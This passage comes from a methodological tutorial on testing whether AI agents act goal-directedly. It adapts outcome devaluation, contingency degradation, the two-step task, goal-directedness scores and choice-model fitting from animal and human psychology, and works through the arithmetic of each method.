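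After each answer, the experimenter removes the rules that it contradicts and recalculates the probabilities. If 1-3-5 gets a yes, trying it again provides no information, while 1-2-3 now provides a full bit because it separates the two remaining rules. The experimenter also needs to compare the agent's average gain with that of random queries, because in some tasks random queries can be quite informative and an agent could score well without any strategy. In this example, random queries start at about 0.15 bits each, since three different numbers drawn at random are in rising order one time in six and hardly ever rise by exactly two.

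The main weakness of this score is that the experimenter has to supply the list of rules and their probabilities. The list may leave out a rule the agent is seriously considering. For instance, 2-4-6 also fits "the third number is the sum of the first two". If this is added as a fourth, equally likely rule, testing 8-10-12 is worth 0.81 bits instead of zero, because 8-10-12 breaks the new rule but fits the other three. An experimenter using the shorter list would call the query useless, even though it was a sensible way to check the sum rule.

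Blicket problems largely avoid this difficulty. If any group of objects could be the blickets and the machine follows one of the three rules, there are 37 distinct hypotheses with four objects and 749 with eight. A computer can score every possible test against all of them. In open-ended tasks, the experimenter can collect a list of rules from people and other models, then check whether the agent's score depends heavily on which rules are on the list.

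The experimenter can also estimate the agent's hypothesis by adding blank trials, which give no feedback, to Wason's task. Just before the agent makes a query, the experimenter copies the session and asks the copies to bet points on whether various untried triples fit the rule. If they bet on yes for 8-10-12 and 20-22-24 but on no for 1-3-5 and 1-2-3, their choices fit "even numbers rising by two", whatever the agent has announced. If the agent then tries 1-3-5 in the original session, the experimenter can count it as a negative test from the bets alone.

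A fixed list of varied queries could also have a high information gain. To test whether earlier answers guide the search, the experimenter can copy the session after a query and give a different answer in each copy. Suppose all four rules are still possible and the agent tries 1-3-5. After a yes, only "any numbers rising by two" and "any rising numbers" remain, so 1-2-4 gives 1 bit of information and 8-10-12 gives none. After a no, only "even numbers rising by two" and the sum rule remain, so 8-10-12 gives 1 bit and 1-2-4 gives none. Both answers can be truthful because the hidden rule in each copy can be one that fits everything the agent has seen. An agent that follows a fixed list will ask the same next question in both copies, while an agent that uses the evidence should tend to ask 1-2-4 after a yes and 8-10-12 after a no.

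## Testing whether an action depends on its outcome

An agent can know which action produces which result and still act from habit. To test whether it acts for the sake of the result, an experimenter can change the result's value, or deliver it whether or not the agent acts, and see whether the agent's behaviour changes.

### Making a reward worthless

Adams and Dickinson (1981) used outcome devaluation with rats to tell goal-directed actions from habits. *Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual procedure. A rat learns to press a lever for food. The experimenter then makes the food less desirable, for example by letting the rat eat its fill. In the test, the rat can press the lever again but gets no food. A rat that presses for the food should press less, while one that presses from habit should keep pressing.

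The rat must not have access to the lever while the food loses its value. If it pressed and received food it no longer wanted, it would learn a lower value for pressing itself. Under incremental value learning with a learning rate of 0.3, a stored value of 0.8 would drop to 0.56 after one worthless result and 0.39 after two. The rat would soon stop pressing, even if it had never learned what pressing produces. The test is run without food for the same reason.

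However, getting no food also makes pressing less valuable, so any rat will press less as the test goes on. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015) explain the usual solution in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*. The animal learns two actions that earn different rewards, such as pressing two levers for pellets of different flavours, and the experimenter devalues only one flavour. A general loss of motivation and the missing food should affect both levers equally, so any difference between them has to come from the animal knowing which lever produces which flavour.

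A simple devaluation score is

D = (V − W) / (V + W),

where V is the number of presses for the flavour that kept its value and W is the number for the flavour that lost it. Suppose three rats produce these results in the test:

| Rat | Presses for valued flavour | Presses for devalued flavour | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts for the food | 24 | 6 | 0.6 |
| Acts from habit | 14 | 14 | 0 |
| Acts from habit but prefers one lever | 18 | 12 | 0.2 |

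If the second rat pressed each lever 20 times in an equal period of training, it now presses the devalued lever 30% less. An experiment with only that lever would have made the rat look partly sensitive to the devaluation. If the third rat already favoured the same lever by 24 presses to 16 in training, its score was also 0.2 before the devaluation. Devaluing each flavour for half of the animals cancels out such preferences on average. The experimenter should also offer both flavours freely to check that the devaluation worked.

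Some experiments devalue the food by pairing it with an unpleasant injection of lithium chloride. Carvalho and colleagues report that rats usually pass the test after moderate training but often keep pressing after extensive training. *Navigation through the complex world* (2023) reports that disrupting the dorsolateral striatum, a deep brain region, keeps actions sensitive to devaluation, which suggests that the region supports habits. The effect of long training is less reliable in people. Schulz and Scheuber cite five failed attempts by de Wit and colleagues to create habits in healthy people through overtraining. Experimenters therefore cannot assume that long training has made an AI agent's behaviour habitual.

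### Rewards that arrive anyway

Contingency degradation changes the link between an action and its outcome without changing the outcome's value. The experimenter supplies the outcome even when the agent has not taken the action, until taking it no longer makes the outcome more likely.

A test of an AI agent needs a penalty for acting, because otherwise the agent loses nothing by repeating an action that no longer affects the outcome. Suppose that calling a tool deducts 1 point and produces a token worth 5 points on 60% of turns. No token arrives without a call, so calling earns an average of 2 points per turn and waiting earns none. The test harness then starts to give out tokens on 60% of the turns without a call. ΔP, the difference that the action makes to the probability of the outcome, falls from 0.6 to zero. Calling still earns an average of 2 points per turn, but waiting now earns 3,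 so the agent should stop calling.

As with the catalogue lookups earlier, an agent that stores a value only for calling would continue to call. But an agent that also stores a value for waiting would stop once that value rose from 0 to 3, even without representing any causal link between calls and tokens. Contingency degradation can therefore reveal a fixed habit, but it cannot alone show that the agent understands what its action causes. Devaluation is a stricter test of stored values because the agent takes neither action while the outcome loses its worth.

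### Letting a language model discover that a token is worthless

In studies of people, experimenters often tell participants which outcomes have been devalued. *Exploring Habits in Anorexia Nervosa* describes the "slips-of-action" task, in which people first learn which response to each cue earns points. The experimenter then crosses out pictures of the outcomes that now lose them points. People should then respond only to cues whose outcomes are still valuable, but habit may make them respond to the others too.

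Announcing that an outcome has lost its value causes a problem when testing language models. If the prompt states that slate-coloured tokens are now worthless, a model can avoid them simply because it follows instructions well. It might avoid them just as reliably if the prompt called them unlucky. The agent should therefore learn the new value through its own experience, separately from the action under test.

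For example, a harness could give a model two request tools, K and M. Calls to K produce amber tokens and calls to M produce slate tokens. In the first stage, the agent calls each tool 20 times and exchanges the tokens at a shop for 5 points each. In the second stage, the tools are unavailable. The harness gives the agent tokens of both kinds to exchange, and the shop now pays 5 points for amber but nothing for slate. The harness doesn't announce the change. In the third stage, the tools are available again, but each call returns only "request recorded", and the agent doesn't see its tokens or points until the session is over.

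To favour K, the agent has to combine what it learned about the tools in the first stage with what it learned about the tokens in the second. An agent that stored only the average points from each tool would call both equally often. An agent that makes 16 of its 20 test calls to K has a devaluation score of 0.6. The experimenter should make amber the worthless token in half the sessions and include sessions in which neither token loses value.

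An agent could still score low because it lacks the relevant knowledge. To check, the experimenter can save the session before the test and run copies of it. In some copies, the agent chooses directly between an amber and a slate token. In others, it bets points on which token each tool produces. If it chooses amber and wins its bets but still calls M as often as K, it has the relevant knowledge but does not use it when choosing a tool. If it loses the bets, the devaluation score is weak evidence about habit.

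This design tests adaptation within a session. A reinforcement-learning network with frozen weights might be unable to learn about the change, for instance if it receives no reward signal as input. It would then be certain to fail, and the failure would be uninformative. For such a network, the experimenter has to let training continue during the second stage, without the original action, and then freeze the weights for the test. Another copy should go through the same number of updates with the outcome's value unchanged, in case further training alone alters the behaviour. The outcome must also be out of sight during the test, because a network that has learned to steer away from a visible object can avoid it without having learned which earlier action leads there.

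### A test of two explanations for compulsion

Schulz and Scheuber propose a devaluation experiment to compare explanations of compulsive behaviour in people. They start from a study by Gillan and colleagues, in which patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder more often kept responding for outcomes that the experimenters had declared worthless. Either weak goal-directed control or unusually strong habits could explain this. The proposed experiment trains one copy of a language-model agent briefly and another at length. It then devalues an outcome, with or without an announcement, and tests the agent without feedback. In the unannounced version, the outcome simply stops earning a reward during a stage of its own. For an agent that keeps responding, the explanations make different predictions:

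| Explanation | Effect of longer training | Knowledge of which response earns which outcome | Effect of blocking the pathway from cue to response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak goal-directed control | little or none | impaired | agent stays insensitive |
| Excess habit | creates the insensitivity | intact | agent becomes sensitive again |

A model could produce the pattern in the first two columns of results from its general knowledge, since plenty of text explains that long practice creates habits. Schulz and Scheuber therefore also want a "told copy", which reads a description of the training but is not trained that way. If the told copy behaves like the trained one, the comparison has not shown that training adds anything. The told copy must first pass a separate task that shows it can use such a description, because a small model may fail to use one.

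Schulz and Scheuber consider the last column the most informative because blocking a pathway changes the network but not its input text. However, this works only if the parts responsible for habits can be distinguished from those responsible for goal-directed control. They describe the design but report no results from it, and devaluation experiments run on trained agents seem hard to find.

The agent in *Habits and goals in synergy* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2023) partly meets this requirement. They trained a simulated robot by reinforcement learning and gave it an internal variable called "intention". In habitual mode, the agent draws its intention from a fixed distribution that contains no information about a goal. In goal-directed mode, it searches for an intention whose predicted results match a goal, such as a view from a certain place. The same network turns either kind of intention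 into movements. Han and colleagues report that the agent could switch from habitual to goal-directed behaviour without further training.

This agent would be useful for checking the devaluation test itself, because the experimenter knows which mode is active. With its weights frozen, the agent should keep visiting a devalued place in habitual mode and be able to go elsewhere in goal-directed mode. But the experimenter supplies the goal, so going elsewhere would not show that the agent had lowered the outcome's value on its own.

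An agent may also fail because it has repeated an action often, regardless of reward. *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) notes that recent theories attribute habits to repetition instead of equating them with stored reward values. A language model might likewise continue a pattern of calls because the pattern fills its prompt. To separate the effects of repetition and reward, the harness could make the agent call one tool 40 times, with a reward on half of the calls, and another 20 times, with a reward on every call. Each tool then produces 20 rewards. An agent that relies on average reward should prefer the second tool, while one that continues the more frequent pattern should prefer the first.

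### Knowing the outcome without planning a route

An agent can pass a devaluation test without planning. Reinforcement-learning researchers distinguish model-based control, which works out the consequences of actions from a model of the environment, from model-free control, which uses stored values. Carvalho and colleagues discuss a third possibility, the successor representation. An agent that uses it stores a prediction of where each starting point eventually leads, but not the steps in between. If the final reward changes, the agent can combine its stored prediction with the new reward and choose correctly at once.

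Such an agent fails when an intermediate step changes. Carvalho and colleagues describe an experiment by Momennejad and colleagues (2017) that used this difference. People learned two routes. The first led from its starting point through a middle point to $10, and the second led through another middle point to $1. They then relearned only the later part of each route, beginning at the middle points. In one condition, the rewards at the two ends swapped. In the other, the rewards stayed where they were, but each middle point now led to the opposite end. Finally, people chose between the two original starting points. The second was now better in both conditions, but different learners would choose differently:

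| What the agent relies on | Choice after rewards swap | Choice after routes swap |
|---|---|---|
| Stored values | first starting point | first starting point |
| Stored predictions of where each start leads | second starting point | first starting point |
| Step-by-step planning | second starting point | second starting point |

People adapted both when the rewards were swapped and when the routes changed, but they did significantly better with swapped rewards. Momennejad and colleagues concluded that people combine planning with stored predictions. Carvalho and colleagues point to an alternative in which a learner keeps track of which predictions tend to vary together. New information about a middle point can then also update the prediction for the starting point, even though the learner hasn't returned there. People's partial success with changed routes therefore doesn't prove that they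 mentally simulated the routes.

The token experiment can include the same comparison. Tokens could buy vouchers, which the agent exchanges for points. In the second stage, the vouchers keep their value, but each kind of token now buys the voucher that the other kind used to buy. An agent that has stored only "K leads to the good voucher" will continue to favour K. It is still acting to get the good voucher, but on outdated information. So devaluation can support the claim that an action depends on its outcome without settling whether the agent plans.

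### The two-step task

Devaluation gives few observations, because the experimenter can make an outcome worthless only once or twice in a session. The two-step task tests for planning on every trial. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* describes the original version. The agent first chooses between two actions. Action A leads to place 1 on 70% of trials and to place 2 on the other 30%, and action B does the reverse. At each place, the agent then chooses between two options whose chances of giving a reward change slowly over the session.

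The informative trials are those with a rare transition. Suppose both places have a value of 0.5. The agent chooses A, unexpectedly arrives at place 2 and gets a reward, which raises the value of place 2 to 0.7. A planning agent reasons that B is the more reliable way to return there:

value of A = 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.56

value of B = 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.64

It should therefore switch to B. An agent that stores a value for each first action learns only that A ended in a reward. If A's value also rises from 0.5 to 0.7 while B's stays at 0.5, the agent will repeat A.

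The same arithmetic gives the preferred next action in the other cases, assuming that a failure lowers a value from 0.5 to 0.3:

| What happened after A | Planning: A against B | Planning agent's next choice | Stored values: A against B | Value learner's next choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place 1, reward | 0.64 / 0.56 | A | 0.7 / 0.5 | A |
| Place 1, no reward | 0.36 / 0.44 | B | 0.3 / 0.5 | B |
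| Place 2, reward | 0.56 / 0.64 | B | 0.7 / 0.5 | A |
| Place 2, no reward | 0.44 / 0.36 | A | 0.3 / 0.5 | B |

The two agents differ only after a rare transition. Experimenters usually calculate how often an agent repeats its first action after each of the four combinations of common or rare transition and reward or no reward. A value learner repeats the action more often after a reward, whether the transition was common or rare. A planning agent repeats it more often after a reward that follows a common transition, and less often after a reward that follows a rare one.

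### A planning pattern from model-free training

In *Learning to Reinforcement Learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) gave a version of this task to a recurrent neural network, which carries information from one step to the next in its internal activity. They used a model-free algorithm to train the network on many related tasks so that it learned how to adapt to a new one, an approach called meta-reinforcement learning. They then froze the network's weights, so it could adapt only by using its inputs, which included its last action and reward.

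The way the network learned to adapt could differ from the algorithm that trained it. In a separate bandit task, the network behaved as if it used a higher learning rate when the odds changed quickly, though nobody had programmed it to. In the two-step task, its behaviour showed the pattern expected from planning.

In that version, each first action led to its usual place 75% of the time and to the other place 25% of the time. One place paid out 90% of the time and the other 10%, and the better place was chosen at random for each ten-trial episode. The better first action was rewarded on 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70% of trials, and the worse one on 30%. When the researchers removed the reward from the network's inputs, its performance fell to chance, so the frozen network's choices depended on recent outcomes.

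Researchers later applied such tests to language models. Schulz and Scheuber cite a study in which GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, showed signs of planning in a choice task presented as text. CogBench, a 2024 benchmark by Coda-Forno and colleagues, used the two-step task and six other psychology experiments to test 35 language models. It found that asking models to take a step back before answering made their choices look more model-based. These early results are a poor guide to what current models do. They also depend on the assumption that the choice pattern reveals planning.

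### Other strategies that look like planning

Akam and colleagues challenged that assumption with simulated agents. In the original task, planning has almost no advantage. Their planning agent earned a reward on 55.7% of trials and a simple value learner on 55.8%, while random choices earned one on 50%. Training an agent only to earn rewards would therefore do little to make it learn to plan.

They then simplified the task so that planning would increase reward. The common transition now occurred on 80% of trials, and each place had only one option. One place gave a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, and these probabilities swapped between blocks. The planning agent earned rewards on 64.9% of trials and the value learner on 59.4%. Unexpectedly, the value learner now also showed the planning pattern, although its updates ignored which place it had reached.

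The cause was the agent's stored values before each trial. When these clearly favoured one action, that action was usually the correct one, meaning the one that normally led to the better place. A correct choice produces a common transition with a reward on 64% of trials (0.8 × 0.8), compared with 16% (0.8 × 0.2) for a wrong choice. A rare transition with a reward follows 4% of correct choices (0.2 × 0.2) and 16% of wrong ones (0.2 × 0.8). Rewards after rare transitions therefore tended to come when the agent had only a weak preference for its action and was more likely to switch anyway.

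Akam and colleagues confirmed that the analysis avoids this problem if it includes whether the agent chose the correct action, as well as the outcome and the transition. With this addition, the sign of planning remained for the planning agent, and the false sign disappeared for the value learner.

The correction cannot detect an agent that uses the place of the last reward as a cue. This agent learns a separate value for each action in four situations: reward in place 1, no reward in place 1, reward in place 2, and no reward in place 2. With practice, it learns to choose A after a reward in place 1 or no reward in place 2, and B otherwise. These choices match the planning agent's in every row of the table above, but this agent makes them without predicting where an action will lead. Outcomes from before the last trial distinguish the two agents, because they affect the planning agent's choices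 but not this agent's.

An agent that uses latent-state inference is harder to distinguish from a planning agent. It estimates which place is currently better and responds to each estimate in a fixed way. Like the planning agent, it learns from several past trials, and it earned about as many rewards in the simulations. The usual analyses of repeated choices could not separate the two strategies, but comparing how well complete models of each strategy fitted the choices could.

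The network in the 2016 experiment could have used either strategy. The transitions were the same in every training episode, and the better place was always one of two. The network could therefore have learned to choose A after a reward in place 1 and B after a reward in place 2. Wang and colleagues noted that their result had other interpretations and cited Akam and colleagues.

A later version of the task makes fixed responses less useful by changing the transitions. *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle* used a version in which a cue signals when the transitions reverse. After a reversal that makes A usually lead to place 2, an agent that still responds to a reward there by choosing B is making a mistake. But an agent that practises long enough under both cues can learn a fixed set of responses for each. A stricter test would use a pattern of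 transitions that never occurred in training. The experimenter could show the agent where A and B now lead during several unrewarded trials, then resume the task. The agent would learn the new routes through separate experience, just as it learns the outcome's new value in the token experiment.

### How fully an agent uses its abilities

An agent can also pursue a goal half-heartedly. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. Their measure is

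GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result).

A score of 1 means the agent did as well as its abilities allow, and 0 means it did no better than chance.

In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Block heights ranged from 5 to 10 cm, and each measurement had a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. The model could take any number of measurements. A single measurement of an 8 cm block has a typical error of 0.8 cm, while the average of 16 measurements has a typical error of 0.2 cm.

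To test each model's measuring ability, the researchers also asked it only to estimate the height of one block. They then simulated the towers it would have built if it had measured equally well in the larger task. With five blocks, two random blocks have an average total height of 15 cm, and the tallest two have an average of about 17.5 cm. Suppose a model's measuring ability would allow an average of 17 cm, and its actual towers average 16.5 cm. Its score is (16.5 − 15)/(17 − 15) = 0.75. An experimenter who compared its towers with the perfect result would get (16.5 − 15)/(17.5 − 15) = 0.6 and would mistake some of the effect of poor measurement for a lack of effort.

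Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in spring 2025. Besides measuring, the models had to divide blocks into two towers of similar height, build those towers despite distractions and actions that sometimes went wrong, and combine this with measurement. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness on at least some tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took significantly fewer measurements when measuring was only part of a larger task. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a specified set of towers, but they did no better than other models when they also had to plan the towers. The ranking of models was fairly similar across tasks, which suggests that the goal-directedness score reflects something more general than performance in one game.

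Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers modestly, but not to the level its abilities allowed. Telling it that the answer didn't matter made them worse. This second prompt resembles an announced devaluation and is ambiguous in the same way. The model may have put in less effort because the outcome had lost its value, or because it took the remark as an instruction to be careless.

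The score depends on how well the separate tests capture ability. If a model is also careless when it measures a single block, the researchers will underestimate what it can do. In the example above, a model capable of 17 cm might measure so carelessly in the separate test that the simulation gives it 16.5 cm, and its score would then be a perfect 1. Conversely, a model may do its best and still get a low score if the larger task needs an ability that the separate tests leave out, such as keeping track of five estimates at once.

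Everitt and colleagues read the records and found that models nearly always had the right general approach, and they ruled out prompt length as an explanation for the poorer measurements. But they excluded runs in which a model failed to finish in a reasonable number of steps. Most of these runs came from smaller models, so the exclusions may have affected those models' scores. The researchers also left out reasoning models, which often invented the environment's replies, so the results may not apply to current agents. Developers may also have trained the models to pursue other goals, such as finishing quickly or keeping their output short.

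Even a perfect score would not show that an agent's actions depend on the current value of the outcome. An agent that always builds the tallest tower would score 1 in this task and keep building tall towers after they had become worthless. An experimenter could combine the two approaches by letting the agent discover, through separate exchanges, that short towers now earn more.

### Changing the layout but not the difficulty

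An agent may fail more often after its environment changes simply because the new task is harder. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* avoids this problem by changing mazes in ways that preserve their size, their wall density and the length of the shortest route. The researchers tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, which saw the whole maze as text and moved one square at a time towards a goal. They reflected the mazes, rotated them by 90 degrees, swapped rows with columns, or exchanged the start and the goal.

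The model made more mistakes in larger mazes and in those with more walls, but none of the four changes had a statistically significant effect. Rotation turns horizontal corridors into vertical ones, whose squares are further apart in the text, so a model that relied on the order of the text could easily have done worse on rotated mazes. The stable results suggest that the model responded to the position of the goal and the walls rather than relying on a particular direction or layout.

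The researchers also added a key. When a locked door blocked the route, the model collected the key and reached the goal in every run. When they removed the door, the model still picked up the now useless key in 17% of runs. It reached the goal in 98.9% of all runs without a door, so the detours rarely prevented success. The model may pick up the key because keys are usually useful in games, which would resemble a habit that persists after its outcome has lost its value.

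The study also reports that 75% of the model's wrong moves when there was no door led towards the key. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many would have done so by chance. If the goal is up and to the right while the key is down and to the left, every wrong move in open space leads towards the key. Running the same mazes without a key would provide that baseline.

In another version, two equally short routes led to the goal, with a useless key on one of them. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. It succeeded in 71.4% of runs with the key present and 75.5% without it. With 100 pairs of runs, that is a difference of about four runs, which is too few to show that the key reduced success. The pickup rate is also limited evidence that the key attracted the model, because the model may have preferred that side anyway. The experimenter should record how often it takes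 the same route when the key is absent, and put the key on each route equally often.

Using a fully visible maze also reduced the risk of mistaking inability for lack of a goal. The researchers found that language models, including leading ones, did poorly when they could see only part of a maze, and often retraced their steps for no reason. A model that has lost track of where it has been could look as if it has stopped pursuing the goal. The experimenter should therefore first check that the model can reach the goal when it can see the whole maze. If it can, but it wanders when its view is limited, the experimenter can give it an accurate map of the squares it has visited. If the wandering then stops, the problem was memory or mapping. If it continues, the model may still have trouble deciding where to explore, so the experimenter would need to test that ability before treating the wandering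 as evidence about its goals.

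## Fitting models to an agent's choices

Agents that choose in different ways can have the same lose-shift rate, the share of losses after which an agent switches options. Suppose one agent switches after two losses in a row, and another switches after each loss with probability one third. While both options pay half the time, both agents have a lose-shift rate of one third. If the current option starts to pay only 20% of the time, the first agent leaves it after 2.8 trials on average, and the second after 3.75. The lose-shift rate doesn't capture this difference because it depends only on the last outcome, while an agent's choice may depend on many earlier ones.

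A choice model is a set of equations that takes everything the agent has chosen and received so far and gives a probability for each possible next choice. Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, explain how to use such models with people and animals, and the same steps work for AI agents. The experimenter writes down rival models, simulates them on the planned task, and checks that the analysis can recover the models and parameters that produced the simulated choices. The experimenter then fits the models to the agent's real choices, compares them, and uses the best one to generate new choices on the task. Wilson and Collins warn that modelling rarely helps if simpler measures show no sign of the effect.

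### Writing down the rivals

In a reversal task, one candidate is incremental value learning with separate rates for wins and losses. If a win counts as r = +1, a loss counts as r = −1, and both options start with a value of zero, the agent updates the option it chose:

V ← V + α₊(r − V) after a win

V ← V + α₋(r − V) after a loss.

An agent with a high α₊ and a low α₋ learns quickly from wins and hardly at all from losses.

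The model also needs a rule that turns values into choices. The usual one is the softmax rule:

P(A) = exp(βV_A) / (exp(βV_A) + exp(βV_B)).

Here β, which psychologists call the inverse temperature, sets how strongly a difference in value affects the agent's choice. If A's value is 0.5 higher than B's, the agent picks A with probability 0.62 when β is 1 and 0.92 when β is 5. When a language model answers in one word, doubling the sampling temperature halves β, so a fitted β describes the agent only at the sampling temperature used in the test.

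A latent-state model has beliefs instead of stored values. In the three-state task of Wang and colleagues, for example, planet E wins 80%, 50% or 20% of the time, and planet V wins the rest of the time. Let b(s) be the agent's belief that state s holds. After it chooses planet a and sees outcome r, Bayes' rule gives

b′(s) = P(r | a, s) b(s) / Σ P(r | a, u) b(u), summed over the three states u.

If the state changes with probability ε after each trial, and either of the other two is equally likely to follow, the belief before the next trial is

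b_next(s) = (1 − ε) b′(s) + (ε/2)(1 − b′(s)).

The agent then works out each planet's expected chance of winning and applies the softmax rule to those numbers. Suppose all three states are equally likely at first, ε is 0.1, and the agent loses on E. Its estimate for E falls from 0.50 to 0.40, and its estimate for V rises to 0.60, although it has never visited V. The value learner would have changed only E. (In the actual task, the timing of a change depended on the agent's own choices, so a constant ε is a simplification.)

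Wilson and Collins insist that competing models should have a real chance of explaining the data. Their set for a two-option task includes random responding, noisy win-stay-lose-shift, and a "choice kernel", which tends to repeat recent choices regardless of their outcomes. They also recommend modelling influences on choice that are not themselves of interest. In one of their simulations, agents had a built-in preference for one side. A model without a term for that preference estimated the learning rate and β poorly, and adding the term made the estimates much more accurate. A language model may prefer a particular option label, so a model fitted to its choices should usually include such a term.

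### Likelihood and the price of a parameter

To fit a model, the experimenter looks for the parameters θ that make the agent's observed choices most probable. The probability of the whole sequence is the product of the probabilities of the individual choices. This product is tiny, so experimenters add up logarithms instead:

LL(θ) = Σ log P(c_t | h_t, θ),

where c_t is the choice on trial t and h_t is the history before it. A computer tries many values of θ and keeps the set with the highest total. The search can get stuck on a set that is only better than its neighbours, so Wilson and Collins advise starting it from several random points.

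A model with more parameters nearly always fits better. In the extreme case, a model with one parameter per choice fits perfectly and predicts nothing. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) therefore charges for each parameter:

BIC = −2 LL + k log N,

where k is the number of parameters, N is the number of choices, and LL is the best total the model achieved. Lower is better. With 250 choices, an extra parameter is worth including only if it makes the observed choices more than about 16 times as probable (the square root of 250). Testing the fitted model on new sessions is a more direct check, and it is easy with an AI agent because the experimenter can simply run more of them.

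### Two learners that agree after a win

A model can fit well with the wrong parameters. For example, suppose two value learners each use a single learning rate for wins and losses. One has a learning rate of 0.1 and a β of 10, and the other has a rate of 0.5 and a β of 2. After one win, the chosen option has a value of 0.1 for the slow learner and 0.5 for the fast one. Multiplying by β gives 1 for each, so both repeat the choice with a probability of 0.73. The table continues the calculation, with the other option still at zero.

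| Outcomes so far | Rate 0.1, β = 10 | Rate 0.5, β = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| one win | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| two wins | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| three wins | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| two wins, then a loss | 0.67 | 0.44 |

The loss helps distinguish the learners because it cancels more than the fast learner's entire gain but only part of the slow learner's. A choice made after two wins and a loss provides roughly ten times as much evidence about which learner made it as a choice made after two wins alone. If an agent seldom loses, its choices may therefore provide too little evidence to tell the two learners apart, particularly in a short session.

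Long winning streaks help in this example because the fast learner's probability of repeating a choice never rises above 0.88. They help much less when an agent is very consistent. If both values of β are three times as high, both learners repeat a choice with a probability of 0.95 after one win. After ten wins, both probabilities are above 0.99, and telling the learners apart would take hundreds of choices. After two wins and a loss, the probabilities are 0.89 and 0.32. To estimate the learning rate of an agent that almost always repeats a winning choice, the experimenter has to make sure it loses reasonably often.

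Parameter recovery reveals such problems before the real experiment. The experimenter simulates agents with known parameters, fits the model to their choices, and compares the estimates with the true values. Wilson and Collins did this 1,000 times for a value learner choosing between options that paid 20% and 80% of the time. Even with 1,000 trials per simulated agent, they recovered β well only when it was between about 1 and 10. Outside this range, their estimates of the learning rate were also worse. The simulations should use the same number of trials per agent as the real experiment, and parameters in the range that the experimenter expects or has found.

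Model recovery checks whether the analysis can identify the model that generated the choices. The experimenter simulates choices from every candidate model, fits every candidate to each set, and counts how often the true one wins. When Wilson and Collins tried this with five models and fairly noisy choices, random responding always won when it was the true model. The most complex model won only 30% of the time when it was the true one, often losing to random responding. As a result, a win for the most complex model was correct 97% of the time, but a win for random responding was correct only 54% of the time.

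*Increased generalisation in trait anxiety is driven by aversive value transfer* reports that model comparison picked the model that had generated the data in 104 of 120 simulations for one of its two models and 101 of 120 for the other. At these rates, the comparison could still pick the wrong model for a single agent, but a consistent result across many agents is unlikely to come from confusion between the two models.

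### What the fits to language models show

In their reversal study, Wang and colleagues fitted value learners to the choices of DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini-3-Flash, GPT-5.2 and people. The table shows the average estimates for the value learner with separate learning rates for wins and losses. The last two columns are calculated from those averages, again with the other option's value set to zero.

| Agent and schedule | Win rate α₊ | Loss rate α₋ | β | Repeats after one win | Repeats after two wins and a loss |
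|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, fixed | 0.42 | 0.03 | 3.3 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| DeepSeek, random | 0.14 | 0.03 | 7.5 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Gemini, fixed | 0.25 | 0.26 | 7.4 | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| GPT-5.2, fixed | 0.20 | 0.12 | 5.9 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| People | 0.94 | 0.76 | 1.3 | 0.78 | 0.34 |

GPT-5.2 and people have very different learning rates for wins, but after one win the fitted models repeat the choice about equally often. As in the example of the two learners, a high rate with a low β has the same effect as a low rate with a high β. The models do behave differently after the loss, when the one fitted to people usually switches and the one fitted to GPT-5.2 usually stays.

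DeepSeek's results need more caution. Its β more than doubles on the random schedule, which could suggest that unpredictable changes made its choices more deterministic. But its learning rate for wins falls to a third at the same time, and the two changes largely cancel out in the last two columns. Wang and colleagues also fitted a version in which the option the agent did not choose moves towards the opposite outcome:

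V_unchosen ← V_unchosen + κα(−r − V_unchosen),

where α is α₊ after a win and α₋ after a loss, and κ sets the strength of this extra update. In this version, DeepSeek's β is 2.46 on the fixed schedule and 2.50 on the random one. The apparent effect of the schedule on β therefore depends on which equations the researchers chose. The β of the other language models also fell, from 7.4 to 4.7 for Gemini and from 5.9 to 3.3 for GPT-5.2 on the fixed schedule. Wang and colleagues themselves warn that β can become a "catch-all" for whatever the model leaves out.

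DeepSeek's low learning rate for losses is more stable, staying between 0.017 and 0.030 in all four fits. It also agrees with how rarely DeepSeek switched after a loss, which was only about 4% of the time. However, a habit of repeating the last choice would produce much the same pattern. Wang and colleagues mentioned this possibility but did not fit a model that included it.

They also warn that a fitted learning rate can partly reflect inference about hidden states, because a fast value learner can switch as abruptly as an agent that infers a change. The estimate of 0.94 for people may therefore reflect inference rather than an extreme reliance on the latest outcome. The κ of 0.88 for GPT-5.2 on the fixed schedule may also reflect inference, since updating the value of the unchosen planet can produce similar choices. Wang and colleagues suggest that the language models may keep no explicit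 belief about the current state. Their fits cannot test this, because neither of the models they fitted includes such a belief. The paper also reports no recovery tests. It mentions a comparison between the two fitted models and a check of their simulated behaviour, but gives the results of neither.

In their earlier study of bandits with fixed odds, the researchers capped β at 5, and nearly every estimate fell just below that cap. They took this as evidence of highly deterministic choice but conceded that the model might be wrong. A cap also distorts the estimated learning rate. If an agent's true β is 10 and its true learning rate is 0.1, a model with β capped at 5 needs a learning rate of 0.2 to match how often the agent repeats a choice after a first win.

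### Letting the fitted model play

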